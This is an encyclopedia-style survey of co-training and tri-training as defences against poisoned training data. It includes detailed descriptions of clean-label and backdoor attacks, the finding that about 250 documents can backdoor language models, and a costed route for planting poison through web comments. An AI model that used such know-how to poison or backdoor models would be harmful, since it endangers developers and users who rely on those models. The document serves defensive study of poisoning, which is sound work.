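# Multi-model co-training as a defence against poisoned training data

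## Poisoned training data and models that label data for one another

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Someone who can add examples to the training set of a spam filter, an image classifier or a language model, or alter existing ones, can change how the model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

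Multi-model co-training is one family of defences. The developer trains two or more models on the suspect data and lets each learn partly from labels that the others supply. The developer hopes that a poisoned example that misleads one model will not mislead the rest in the same way, so the others can correct the error. The defence depends largely on whether the models make their mistakes independently, since an attacker who corrupts data they all share may be able to make them agree on the wrong answer.

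### Forms of poison

The crudest way to poison training data is to attach wrong labels. A label is the answer that comes with a training example, such as "spam" for an email. A label-flipping attack changes some of the labels and leaves the examples as they were. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, cites a real case of mislabelling in which extremists submitted photographs of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search. Flipping labels takes little skill, but NIST notes that an attacker may have to corrupt a large share of the data to degrade a whole model this way. Anyone who compares the examples with their labels can also see that something is wrong.

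A clean-label attack leaves that reviewer nothing to find, because the altered examples still carry labels that look correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, demonstrated one on a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The attacker picks the image to be misclassified, say a particular fish, and a base image from the other class, a dog. A search procedure then adjusts the dog's pixels to minimise

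‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where x is the poison image, t the target fish, b the original dog and f the network's internal representation of an image. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish inside the network. The second, weighted by β, keeps it looking like a dog to a person. An honest reviewer labels the result "dog", the network shifts its boundary to fit that label, and the fish ends up on the dog side too. One such image among 1,801 training examples was enough in all 1,099 trials. The classifier gave its wrong answers with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. Conditions favoured the attacker here, since the victim retrained only the network's last layer. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, they needed about 50 poison images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

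A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the attacker stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of some training images and changes their label to "0". The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the label "0" to any image with the square. Ordinary test images contain no square, so routine testing can easily miss the backdoor. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output.

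Recommender systems suggest products or films to a user based on what similar users bought or rated, and the natural way to poison one is to register fake users. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2002 incident in which malicious users got an unrelated book to appear next to Amazon's recommendation of a Christian classic. Amazon discovered this after a complaint. The incident was a push attack, which raises an item's popularity, whereas a nuke attack lowers it. The paper concentrates on push attacks because an attacker can also demote an item by promoting the items around it until it drops off the list.

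### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only some of the data. A developer gathers examples from unvetted sources, such as web pages, public datasets or user accounts, and then trains the model with trusted code. As Li and colleagues describe this situation, the attacker can manipulate the dataset but not the model, the training schedule or the deployed system, while the defender can change all of them. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term data poisoning for this case and use model poisoning for cases where the attacker alters the training procedure itself. The distinction matters because co-training is a training procedure and offers no protection against someone who can rewrite it.

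The attacker may still know a good deal. Fendley and colleagues point out that many attack papers assume the attacker knows the procedure the victim will use. An attack designed around a particular defence (an adaptive attack) is a much harder test of that defence than one designed for an unprotected model.

The attacker controls a small share of the data, but how small varies a lot. Cinà and colleagues put the limit at 10% of the training set. Wang and colleagues cap both the number of fake users and the number of items each one rates, reasoning that larger numbers are easier to detect. The shares are far lower for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase just before gibberish.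 Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

An outsider could plausibly get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who has no access to anyone's training code, data or model and only posts comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the injected comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed developers' quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages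 to place 250 documents, which automated commenting software could manage.

### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Unlabelled examples are often free, but people have to be paid to label them. A pseudo-label is a training label produced by a model instead of a person or a measurement. In the simplest arrangement, self-training, a model learns from the available labelled examples, predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and trains again on its own predictions. It usually keeps only the predictions it makes with high confidence. The standard measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the predicted label.

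A model trained on its own wrong pseudo-label becomes more confident in the mistake and repeats it in the next round. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect, which it calls confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling from 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 11.40%. Mixup, which reduces a model's confidence by training it on blends of two images and their labels, cut the error to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, mixup was not enough, and the error was 32.10%. Arazo and colleagues then included a minimum number of images from the original labelled set in every training batch, so that the model kept learning from correct labels as well as its own.

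Something similar happens in recent language models. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its accuracy on the 20% of test questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This is a problem for any scheme that keeps the answers a model is most confident in.

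Self-training does not have to make a model more confident, because the expected change is zero if the model trains on faithful random samples of its own output. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the growing confidence to their procedure fitting each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling setting that discards unlikely words. Keeping only confident answers also departs from faithful sampling, and overconfidence got worse in the single run where they tried it.

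Asking one model the same question many times and taking the majority answer also doesn't help much, at least where the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training rewards the samples that match the popular wrong answer and gives no reward to the correct ones, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a wider margin.

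### Labels from other models

If a model cannot be relied on to notice its own mistakes, perhaps a different model can. The general scheme runs as follows.

1. The developer trains two or more models that differ in some respect, such as the features they see, their architecture or their random starting point.
2. Each model proposes labels, either for a pool of unlabelled examples or for the suspect training set itself.
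3. A rule selects the labels worth keeping. It may demand that one model's confidence exceed a threshold, or that several models give the same answer.
4. The selected labels go into the training data of another model, and the cycle repeats.

The practice of having models label data for one another goes back to co-training in 1998 and tri-training in 2005, which were designed for learning from few labels rather than for resisting attacks. When models don't output probabilities, agreement between them is a more useful rule for choosing labels than confidence. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022) applies this rule to recommender systems, using the ratings that two models agree on as training data for a third.

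### Removing, relabelling and outnumbering

The effect on the poison depends on how the developer uses the selected labels. One option is to remove any example whose label the other models reject. NIST describes an early procedure of this sort for network traffic, which relied on a majority vote among models trained on different subsets of the data. When removal works, it eliminates the poison, but a filter strict enough to catch most fake users will also delete real ones. Wang and colleagues object that this biases the recommendations.

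The developer can instead keep the example and replace its label with the one the other models predict. Relabelling suits label-flipping attacks best, because only the label is wrong. It could also make backdoor examples useful for defence, since an image with a black square in the corner and its true label restored would help train the model to ignore the square. Relabelling doesn't help against clean-label attacks, because the poisoned examples already have correct labels.

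The third option is to keep the poisoned data and add pseudo-labelled examples, as Wang and colleagues do. They reason that recommender data are extremely sparse, and that a model with little genuine data is easy to mislead. If 100 of 10,000 ratings are fake, adding 10,000 pseudo-labelled ratings reduces the fake share from 1% to 0.5%.

The results of Souly and colleagues are a reason for caution about that share. Their largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked about equally well on all of them, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But a rare trigger phrase may never occur in clean text, in which case nothing there contradicts what the model has learned about it.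 Fake ratings of a book compete directly with other ratings of the same book, so outnumbering them with sound ratings probably has a better chance of working.

### When models share their errors

That proviso is the weak point, because the models that supply the new labels have usually trained on the suspect data themselves. Their agreement is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

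p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, ρ is zero and they are both wrong on 0.5% of those claims. If the worse model also makes every mistake the better one makes, they are both wrong on 5%, ten times as many, though each model is as accurate as before. Disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's mistakes in the first case and none in the second, but a label the models agree on looks the same in both cases.

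Language models tend to make the same errors even when nobody has deliberately poisoned them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine models and found that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Mixing developers helps less than one would hope. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that rate rose slightly when they read the models' verdicts another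 way.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they follow a pattern from one example to the next. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, corrupted the rewards used to train a language model on mathematics problems and compared the direction of the resulting update with the correct one, where a score of 1 means the directions are the same. With 20% of the rewards flipped at random, the score stayed at about 1. Random flips at a rate ε only shrink the expected update, to 1 − 2ε times its correct size, because the errors cancel. With the same 20% flipped by a rule based on the length of the answer, the score dropped to 0.29, and at 31% it was negative, so training pushed the model the wrong way. The errors in the model's own majority votes were scattered, which helps to explain why self-generated labels often work well when nobody is interfering.

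Poisoned data usually follows a pattern. For example, a trigger always appears with the same wrong label, or fake users all promote the same book. Models that train on the same poisoned data can all learn that pattern. If they do, a rule that keeps the labels they confidently agree on will keep the attacker's labels too.

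## Co-training and tri-training, 1998–2005

The first co-training method kept its two models different by giving them different information about each example. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages from very few labels. A web page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" suggests that the page it points to belongs to a faculty member, and so does the phrase "research interests" on the page itself. Each description is a view, meaning a subset of the features that is enough by itself to predict the label. When a model that sees one view gives a confident answer, that answer can become a training label for a model that sees only the other.

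### The algorithm on web pages

Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22% of the total. They set aside 263 pages for testing and kept the labels of 12 others, three of which were course home pages. The remaining 776 pages formed the unlabelled pool.

1. Draw 75 pages at random from the unlabelled pool.
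2. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled examples and another on their link words.
3. Let each classifier choose four of the 75 pages: the one it rates most likely to be a course page and the three it rates least likely.
4. Add these pages, with their pseudo-labels, to the labelled set that both classifiers use.
5. Draw eight more pages from the pool to refill the selection, and return to step 2.

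After 30 rounds, the labelled set held up to 240 pseudo-labels alongside the 12 human labels. Blum and Mitchell got better results when the classifiers chose from the small random selection than when they chose from the whole pool, presumably because the smaller selection forced them to pick more typical pages. They repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data and averaged the error rates. The combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the other two classifiers.

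| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A classifier that labelled every page "not a course page" would have an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain so few words. The experiment covered only one task on one dataset, and Blum and Mitchell called for more experiments.

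In this version each classifier also trains on its own pseudo-labels, so some of the self-training problem remains. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, note that many later algorithms pass each model only the labels the other chose. They also point out that choosing the most confident examples is not guaranteed to work better than choosing at random.

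### Why one model's mistakes look random to the other

Blum and Mitchell's theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that each view is sufficient, meaning that some rule based on page words alone would classify every page correctly, and so would some rule based on link words alone. The other is conditional independence. Among pages with the same label, the words on a page must carry no information about the words in the links to it:

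Pr(x₁ | x₂) = Pr(x₁ | y)

where x₁ is the page's words, x₂ the link words and y the label. Blum and Mitchell found this somewhat plausible as a starting point, since the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it.

Suppose a crude rule labels a page as a course page whenever it contains the word "handouts". Say 10% of all pages contain the word, and 60% of those are course pages. The rule then finds only 27% of the course pages and wrongly includes 5% of the others. If its labels are used to train the link classifier, nearly three quarters of the course pages carry the wrong label. But under conditional independence, the course pages that the rule misses have the same mix of link words as the ones it finds. Link text that belongs to course pages therefore gets the label "course" about 27% of the time, and other link text gets it about 5% of the time. Given enough unlabelled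 pages, the link classifier can separate the two groups and become far more accurate than the rule that supplied its labels.

The general proof has the same form. Let p be the share of course pages, c the share of pages that the rule selects, and q the share of selected pages that really are course pages. The rule misses a fraction α = 1 − qc/p of the course pages and wrongly selects a fraction β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) of the rest. The two add up to

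α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

which is below 1 whenever the rule does better than chance (q > p). Blum and Mitchell proved that a learning method that can cope with random label noise can also cope with these two error rates as long as their sum is below 1. A weak initial rule and a large supply of unlabelled examples are then enough to reach any desired accuracy.

Blum and Mitchell took the strength of this conclusion as a reason to doubt the independence assumption. If the assumption held exactly, the unlabelled pages alone would narrow the possible answers to four: the correct classification, its exact reverse, "all course pages" and "no course pages". Real unlabelled data are rarely enough to narrow the answers that far.

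Whether the independence assumption holds depends partly on what the attacker can alter. If the attacker can alter some pages but not the links to them, and chooses the pages without regard to their links, the resulting wrong labels still act like random noise when the link classifier trains on them. An attacker who also plants links with a chosen phrase creates a correlation between the two views that the label doesn't explain. Every page with that phrase can then get the same wrong label, and collecting more such pages won't average out the error.

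### Measuring error by disagreement

Blum and Mitchell's theorem gives a developer no way to check how well training has gone. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), supplied one, using only the disagreement between the two models on unlabelled data. The idea is easiest to see with a yes/no question. If the models make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, they disagree at the rate

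e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

If the first model's error rate, e₁, is at most one half, the models disagree at least that often. The developer can therefore measure the disagreement rate without any labels and use it as an upper bound on e₁.

The full theorem covers any number of classes and allows the models to leave some examples unlabelled. Take the examples that the second model assigns to a particular class and the first model also labels, and let d be the share on which their labels differ. With a large enough unlabelled sample, the first model's error rate on that class is at most about d/(1 − 2d). If d is 10%, for example, the error rate is at most about 12.5%. The bound is weaker for smaller samples and more complicated models.

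Letting models decline to answer gives some justification for keeping only confident labels. If a model that rarely answers has to guess the rest of the time, it may look no better than chance, but the theorem can still show that almost all the answers it does give are correct.

However, the developer still needs a few correct labels, because unlabelled data does not show which class is which. Two models that have both swapped "course page" and "other page" agree just as well as two that have them the right way round. The bound also depends on conditional independence, which Dasgupta and colleagues considered at best approximately true in practice. Under that assumption, the two views share only information that comes from the label, so the models can agree closely only if both have learned something about it. But if a trigger is visible in both views, the models can also agree by learning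 the trigger, so low disagreement may mean only that both have learned it well.

### Weaker conditions, and confident mistakes

Later theorists asked how much dependence between the views co-training could tolerate. In *Bootstrapping*, Abney (2002) proposed a condition called weak dependence. For any set S₁ of positive examples defined by the first view and any set S₂ defined by the second, full independence would require Pr(S₂ | S₁) to equal Pr(S₂), whereas weak dependence requires only that it be at least α·Pr(S₂) for some fixed α above zero. Knowing that an example is in S₁ can therefore make it less likely to be in S₂, but by no more than a factor of 1/α.

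*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) showed that this is still a demanding condition. Suppose the first model is confident about a small set of positive examples, and the second trains on them until it misses only 1% of them. If α is 0.1, the second model misses at most 10% of all positive examples, however small the initial set was. One round of labelling would then be nearly enough, so it is hard to see why co-training needs dozens of rounds in practice.

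Their own condition, expansion, concerns the examples on which one model is confident and the other is not. These are the only examples on which one model can help the other. Expansion requires that, whatever sets of positive examples the two models are confident about,

Pr(exactly one confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)]

for some fixed ε above zero. Imagine that page texts fall into many clusters, link texts do too, and each cluster of page texts occurs with only three clusters of link texts. Most pairs of clusters never occur together, so weak dependence fails. But a label for one cluster can spread to the three it occurs with, then to their neighbours, and eventually across the whole class, provided the connections don't leave isolated groups. Balcan and colleagues proved that co-training succeeds under expansion, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to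 1/ε.

In exchange, they had to assume that neither model is ever "confident but wrong". Some simple learners meet this requirement. For instance, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positive examples it has seen, and this never extends beyond the true one. But the guarantee holds only if those examples are correctly labelled. A single distant negative example labelled as positive would stretch the rectangle over everything in between.

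Poisoning breaks the assumption that a model's confident predictions are usually correct. A successful backdoor makes a model confident and wrong on every input with the trigger, and a clean-label attack can do the same for its target. Co-training selects the most confident predictions, so in these cases it favours the poisoned labels.

Balcan and colleagues also studied what happens when the assumption fails by accident. They simulated 10,000 clusters in each view, half positive and half negative, and linked each cluster in one view to three in the other. In different runs, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links joined clusters with opposite labels. All the starting labels were correct. Accuracy rose at first as the positive label spread through the positive clusters. It then fell because the label had also crossed into the negative clusters and was spreading there too. Under their rough mathematical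 model, a lower rate of bad links only postpones the fall.

If co-training spreads wrong labels, an attacker might need to corrupt only a few examples. The developer can limit the damage by stopping when accuracy peaks, but finding the peak requires correctly labelled examples that the attacker has not touched. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) proves that error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a minimum, but the proof still relies on the standard co-training assumptions.

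### Tri-training

Few datasets come with two natural views. In an early alternative, Goldman and Zhou trained two different learning algorithms on the same features. According to *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011), one algorithm labelled examples for the other only if the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from more wrong labels. This required repeated cross-validation, a slow procedure that estimates accuracy by holding out different parts of the labelled data in turn.

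*Tri-Training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) adds a third model, which removes the need to measure the models' confidence in their labels. When two models agree on a label, the algorithm passes it to the third.

1. Draw three random samples from the labelled examples, with replacement (bootstrap samples), and train a classifier on each.
2. For each classifier, collect the unlabelled examples on which the other two agree, together with the label they agree on.
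3. If this batch passes a test, retrain the classifier on the batch and the original labelled examples.
4. Return the pseudo-labelled examples to the unlabelled pool and repeat until no classifier changes.
5. Decide new cases by majority vote.

Because of step 4, a wrong pseudo-label from an early round can be dropped in a later one, whereas in Blum and Mitchell's algorithm it stays in the training set permanently.

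The test in step 3 draws on a 1988 result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird on learning from randomly corrupted labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states that the number of examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − 2η)²), where η is the share of labels that are wrong. By this measure, 1,000 examples with 20% of their labels wrong are as useful as 360 correctly labelled ones. A large enough batch can therefore help even if some of its labels are wrong.

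Zhou and Li apply the formula to successive rounds. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Tri-Training Algorithm for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Density Editing and Cross Entropy Evaluation*, give the resulting condition as

e_t / e_(t−1) < |L_(t−1)| / |L_t| < 1

where |L_t| is the size of the batch in round t and e_t the estimated error rate of its labels. In other words, the batch has to grow while the expected number of wrong labels in it falls. If one round supplied 500 labels with an estimated error rate of 20%, about 100 were wrong. A batch of 800 in the next round passes only if its estimated error rate is below 12.5%. At 15% it would contain about 120 wrong labels, so the algorithm discards labels at random until no more than 666 are left.

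Zhou and Li tested tri-training on standard datasets and on web pages. The final vote sometimes beat three classifiers trained on the true labels of all the unlabelled examples. Tri-training has also improved the accuracy of neural networks. In *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (2018), Ruder and Plank trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of another kind, for which the training data had no labels. Average accuracy was 76.1% without pseudo-labels, 77.4% with self-training and 79.1% with tri-training. Requiring high confidence as well as agreement did not improve ordinary tri-training further. Researchers still use the method where labels are scarce, as in *CASER*, a 2026 study that looks for genes associated with cancer.

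Tri-training's acceptance test is much less useful against an attacker. The algorithm needs e_t, the error rate of the labels on which two models agree, but it has no true labels for the unlabelled examples. *Tri-Training* therefore estimates e_t on the original labelled examples, by counting how often the two models are wrong when they agree. This assumes that the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones. If triggers occur only in the unlabelled pool, the estimate misses them. If the attacker has poisoned the labelled examples, the attacker's labels count as correct, and models that follow the backdoor appear more accurate than they are. Zhao and colleagues note that even without an attacker, the classifiers are weak in the early rounds and tend to mislabel examples.

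Bootstrap sampling doesn't reliably keep poisoned examples out of any model's training data either. Each sample omits about 37% of the labelled examples, so the models differ somewhat; if they were identical, tri-training would reduce to self-training. But for a large dataset, the chance that a sample omits all of k poisoned examples is about e^(−k). With ten poisoned examples, the chance is about one in 22,000 for each model.

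### How much agreement is worth

If two models are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and make their errors independently, they are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). A third model trained on the answers they agree on therefore gets much more accurate labels than either model could supply alone, but 32% of the inputs are left unlabelled.

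Suppose both models have learned the same backdoor. On inputs with the trigger, each gives the attacker's answer 95% of the time and the correct answer otherwise. Both are wrong on 90.25% of these inputs and both are right on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% of them. When they agree, they are right about 0.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that each model follows or ignores the trigger independently of the other, so the models can agree this often without being copies of each other.

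Agreement can increase the share of poisoned examples in the training data. In a pool of 10,000 inputs, 100 of which contain the trigger, the two models would agree on about 6,730 of the clean inputs and 90 of the triggered ones. Triggered inputs would make up 1% of the pool but 1.3% of the newly labelled examples, and nearly all the labels on those triggered inputs would be the attacker's.

If only one of the two models has learned the backdoor and the other is still right on 80% of triggered inputs, they agree on the attacker's answer for 19 of the 100 instead of 90. If the other is right on 95%, they agree on it for about five.

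## Why disagreement between models helps them, and when it stops helping, 2007–2024

The early theory of co-training assumed two views of the data, so it could not explain why tri-training works with only one. In *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007), Wang and Zhou argued that models improve each other because they disagree, and that separate views are just one way to produce that disagreement. Two different learning algorithms, or the same algorithm with two different settings, can also produce it.

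Wang and Zhou gave a fuller version of the theory in 2017, for yes/no questions. It relates each model's error to their disagreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers.

In this version of co-training, both models start from the same l human-labelled examples. In each round, each model labels u randomly chosen examples from the unlabelled pool for the other. Each model then retrains on the human labels and all the pseudo-labels it has received, which produces the classifier that contradicts the fewest of those labels.

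### What one model can learn from another

Suppose two models each have an error of 10%, and the first retrains on 200 human labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels from the second. About 100 of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would contradict about 100 training labels. If the first model didn't change, it would contradict about 20 human labels, plus every pseudo-label on which it disagrees with the second. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on 18% of inputs, which adds 180 contradictions for a total of 200. The perfect classifier fits the training labels much better, so retraining moves the first model towards the right answers.

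Suppose the models share eight of their ten percentage points of error. They disagree on only 4% of inputs, so the unchanged model contradicts 20 human labels and 40 pseudo-labels, or 60 in all. It fits the training labels better than a perfect classifier would, so retraining won't correct it. The developer would need more than 600 human labels for a perfect classifier to fit better. In the 2007 paper's general version of this limit, models that disagree too little can still improve, but only while pseudo-labels are few relative to human labels.

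The proof follows the same accounting. A classifier with error e contradicts about le + ud labels, where d is its disagreement with the peer. A perfect classifier contradicts about ue₂, where e₂ is the peer's error. The gap between them is le + u(d − e₂), so what the peer can teach is the disagreement minus the peer's own error. Wang and Zhou then use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random count is likely to stray from its average, to show that a bad classifier is unlikely to win by luck. In the first round, with high probability, the first model's new error is at most

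e₁√(1 + u/l) − (u/l)(d − e₂)

where e₁ is its old error and d is the disagreement between the retrained first model and the original second one. With as many pseudo-labels as human labels, errors of 10% and a disagreement of 16%, the bound is 8.1%. Over several rounds, the square root grows with the total number of pseudo-labels, and the d − e₂ terms add up.

This is Theorem 1 of the 2017 article. It requires at least (2/e₁²) ln(2|H|/δ) human labels, where |H| is the number of classifiers the model can choose from and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For an error e₁ of 10%, 1,000 possible classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 2,100 labels.

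### How much disagreement is enough

Since √(1 + x) is less than 1 + x/2, the bound is below e₁ whenever d − e₂ is more than e₁/2. The same must hold with the models swapped. Retraining on a peer's labels cannot be expected to increase disagreement with that peer, so the models need enough disagreement from the start. For the guarantee to apply in the first round, their initial disagreement must exceed the larger of

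e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2

When two models each have a 10% error rate, they must disagree on more than 15% of inputs to meet the threshold. Models whose errors are independent disagree on 18%, which is enough, but models that make the same errors on 8% of inputs disagree on only 4%. Two equally accurate models can meet the threshold only if they share less than a quarter of their errors, which in this example means shared errors on less than 2.5% of inputs.

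Wang and Zhou prove that accuracy only bounds how often two classifiers disagree. If their error rates are a and b, they can disagree on any share of inputs from |a − b| to a + b, so two models with 10% error each may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

Even independent models meet the guarantee's condition only for a while. As the first model improves, it makes fewer errors and so disagrees less with its peer. Once its error falls from 10% to 6.25%, it disagrees with a peer that still has 10% error on only 15% of examples, and the guarantee no longer applies. Under Blum and Mitchell's stronger assumptions, co-training could reach any desired accuracy.

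Neural networks probably miss the threshold unless the developer makes them differ a good deal. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. The number of test images on which a pair disagreed was typically between 0.77 and 1 times the number that one network got wrong. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data raised this ratio only to between 1 and 1.1, below the threshold of 1.5 for equally accurate models. Wang and Zhou derived that threshold for yes/no questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, if two networks disagree exactly as often as each is wrong, at least half of each network's mistakes are on images that the other also gets wrong.

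Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Because the models shared so many errors, a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Why the models grow alike

Wang and Zhou's Theorem 2 states that a model retrained on its peer's labels disagrees with that peer no more than before, on average. If the new classifier fitted the peer's latest labels worse than the old one did, it would have to fit the earlier training labels better, which is impossible because the old classifier already fitted those as well as possible. The theorem compares the retrained model with a fixed version of its peer, but in practice both models change at once, and their disagreement can rise for a few rounds.

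According to Theorem 6, after enough rounds neither model changes much, and their disagreement stabilises. By then each model has received so many pseudo-labels that the human labels have little effect. In the extreme case described in the 2007 paper, a model trained almost entirely on its peer's labels reproduces the peer's answers and has about the same error.

Theorem 6 proves only that the disagreement settles at some level, though Wang and Zhou expect that level to be close to zero. When disagreement reaches zero, co-training becomes self-training. Two nearly identical models reinforce each other's mistakes, and Wang and Zhou use this to explain why language researchers had seen accuracy fall when they ran co-training to the end. Later methods such as Co-teaching+ train two networks on examples where they disagree, to keep the networks different.

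### What the experiments found

For their 2007 experiments, Wang and Zhou used Blum and Mitchell's course pages, a set of web advertisements and three tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. Where the data had two views, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on each view. On the UCI tasks, which have one view, they paired a support vector machine with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Unlike in the theory, each model passed the other its most confident labels. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with the threshold calculated from the starting errors.

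| Task (human labels) | Errors at start | Disagreement at start | Threshold | Errors at end | Disagreement at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages (12) | 15.1%, 17.9% | 15.7% | 25.5% | 11.9%, 12.7% | 14.5% |
| Advertisements (28) | 11.4%, 10.0% | 4.6% | 16.4% | 7.9%, 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Chess endgames (70) | 13.7%, 22.0% | 17.5% | 28.9% | 13.4%, 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Mushrooms (6) | 17.3%, 16.8% | 6.0% | 25.7% | 13.0%, 13.4% | 2.7% |
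| Tic-tac-toe (40) | 35.5%, 39.2% | 18.1% | 57.0% | 35.9%, 39.6% | 9.3% |

None of the paper's 21 settings reached the threshold, yet 38 of the 42 models finished with a lower error than they started with. The threshold therefore marks where the theory can guarantee an improvement, but models often improve well below it. The experiments also do not test the theorem directly, because they began with far fewer human labels than it requires. Of the four models that got worse, two were the tic-tac-toe pair in the table, and the other two were support vector machines whose naive Bayes partners made about twice as many errors as they did.

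A better test of the main idea compares two partners for the same model. Wang and Zhou trained a support vector machine on the words of the course pages, starting from 12 labels and an error of 13.7%. The error fell to 12.3% with a small neural network as its partner (initial disagreement 1.8%) and to 9.7% with naive Bayes (initial disagreement 6.9%). Naive Bayes was also slightly more accurate than the neural network at the start, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference.

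Wang and Zhou also stopped training once disagreement had changed by less than 0.1 percentage points over three consecutive rounds. On the mushroom task this saved 18 of 50 rounds and gave errors of 13.0% and 12.9%, slightly lower than after all 50 rounds. The rule needs no labels, but it detects only that the models have stopped changing, so two models that have both learned a backdoor can also meet it.

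### Assumptions that an attacker breaks

Wang and Zhou assume that the initial human labels are correct. In the analysis above, these labels count against a wrong classifier because it contradicts some of them. But if an attacker has planted triggered examples with wrong labels in the initial set, the planted labels count against a correct classifier on triggered inputs and favour one that follows the trigger. Both models start from the same labelled set, so both are pushed towards following the trigger.

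They also assume that wrong pseudo-labels occur at random, because each model labels a random selection of inputs. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), researchers can adapt many efficient algorithms to reach high accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate is below one half by some fixed margin.

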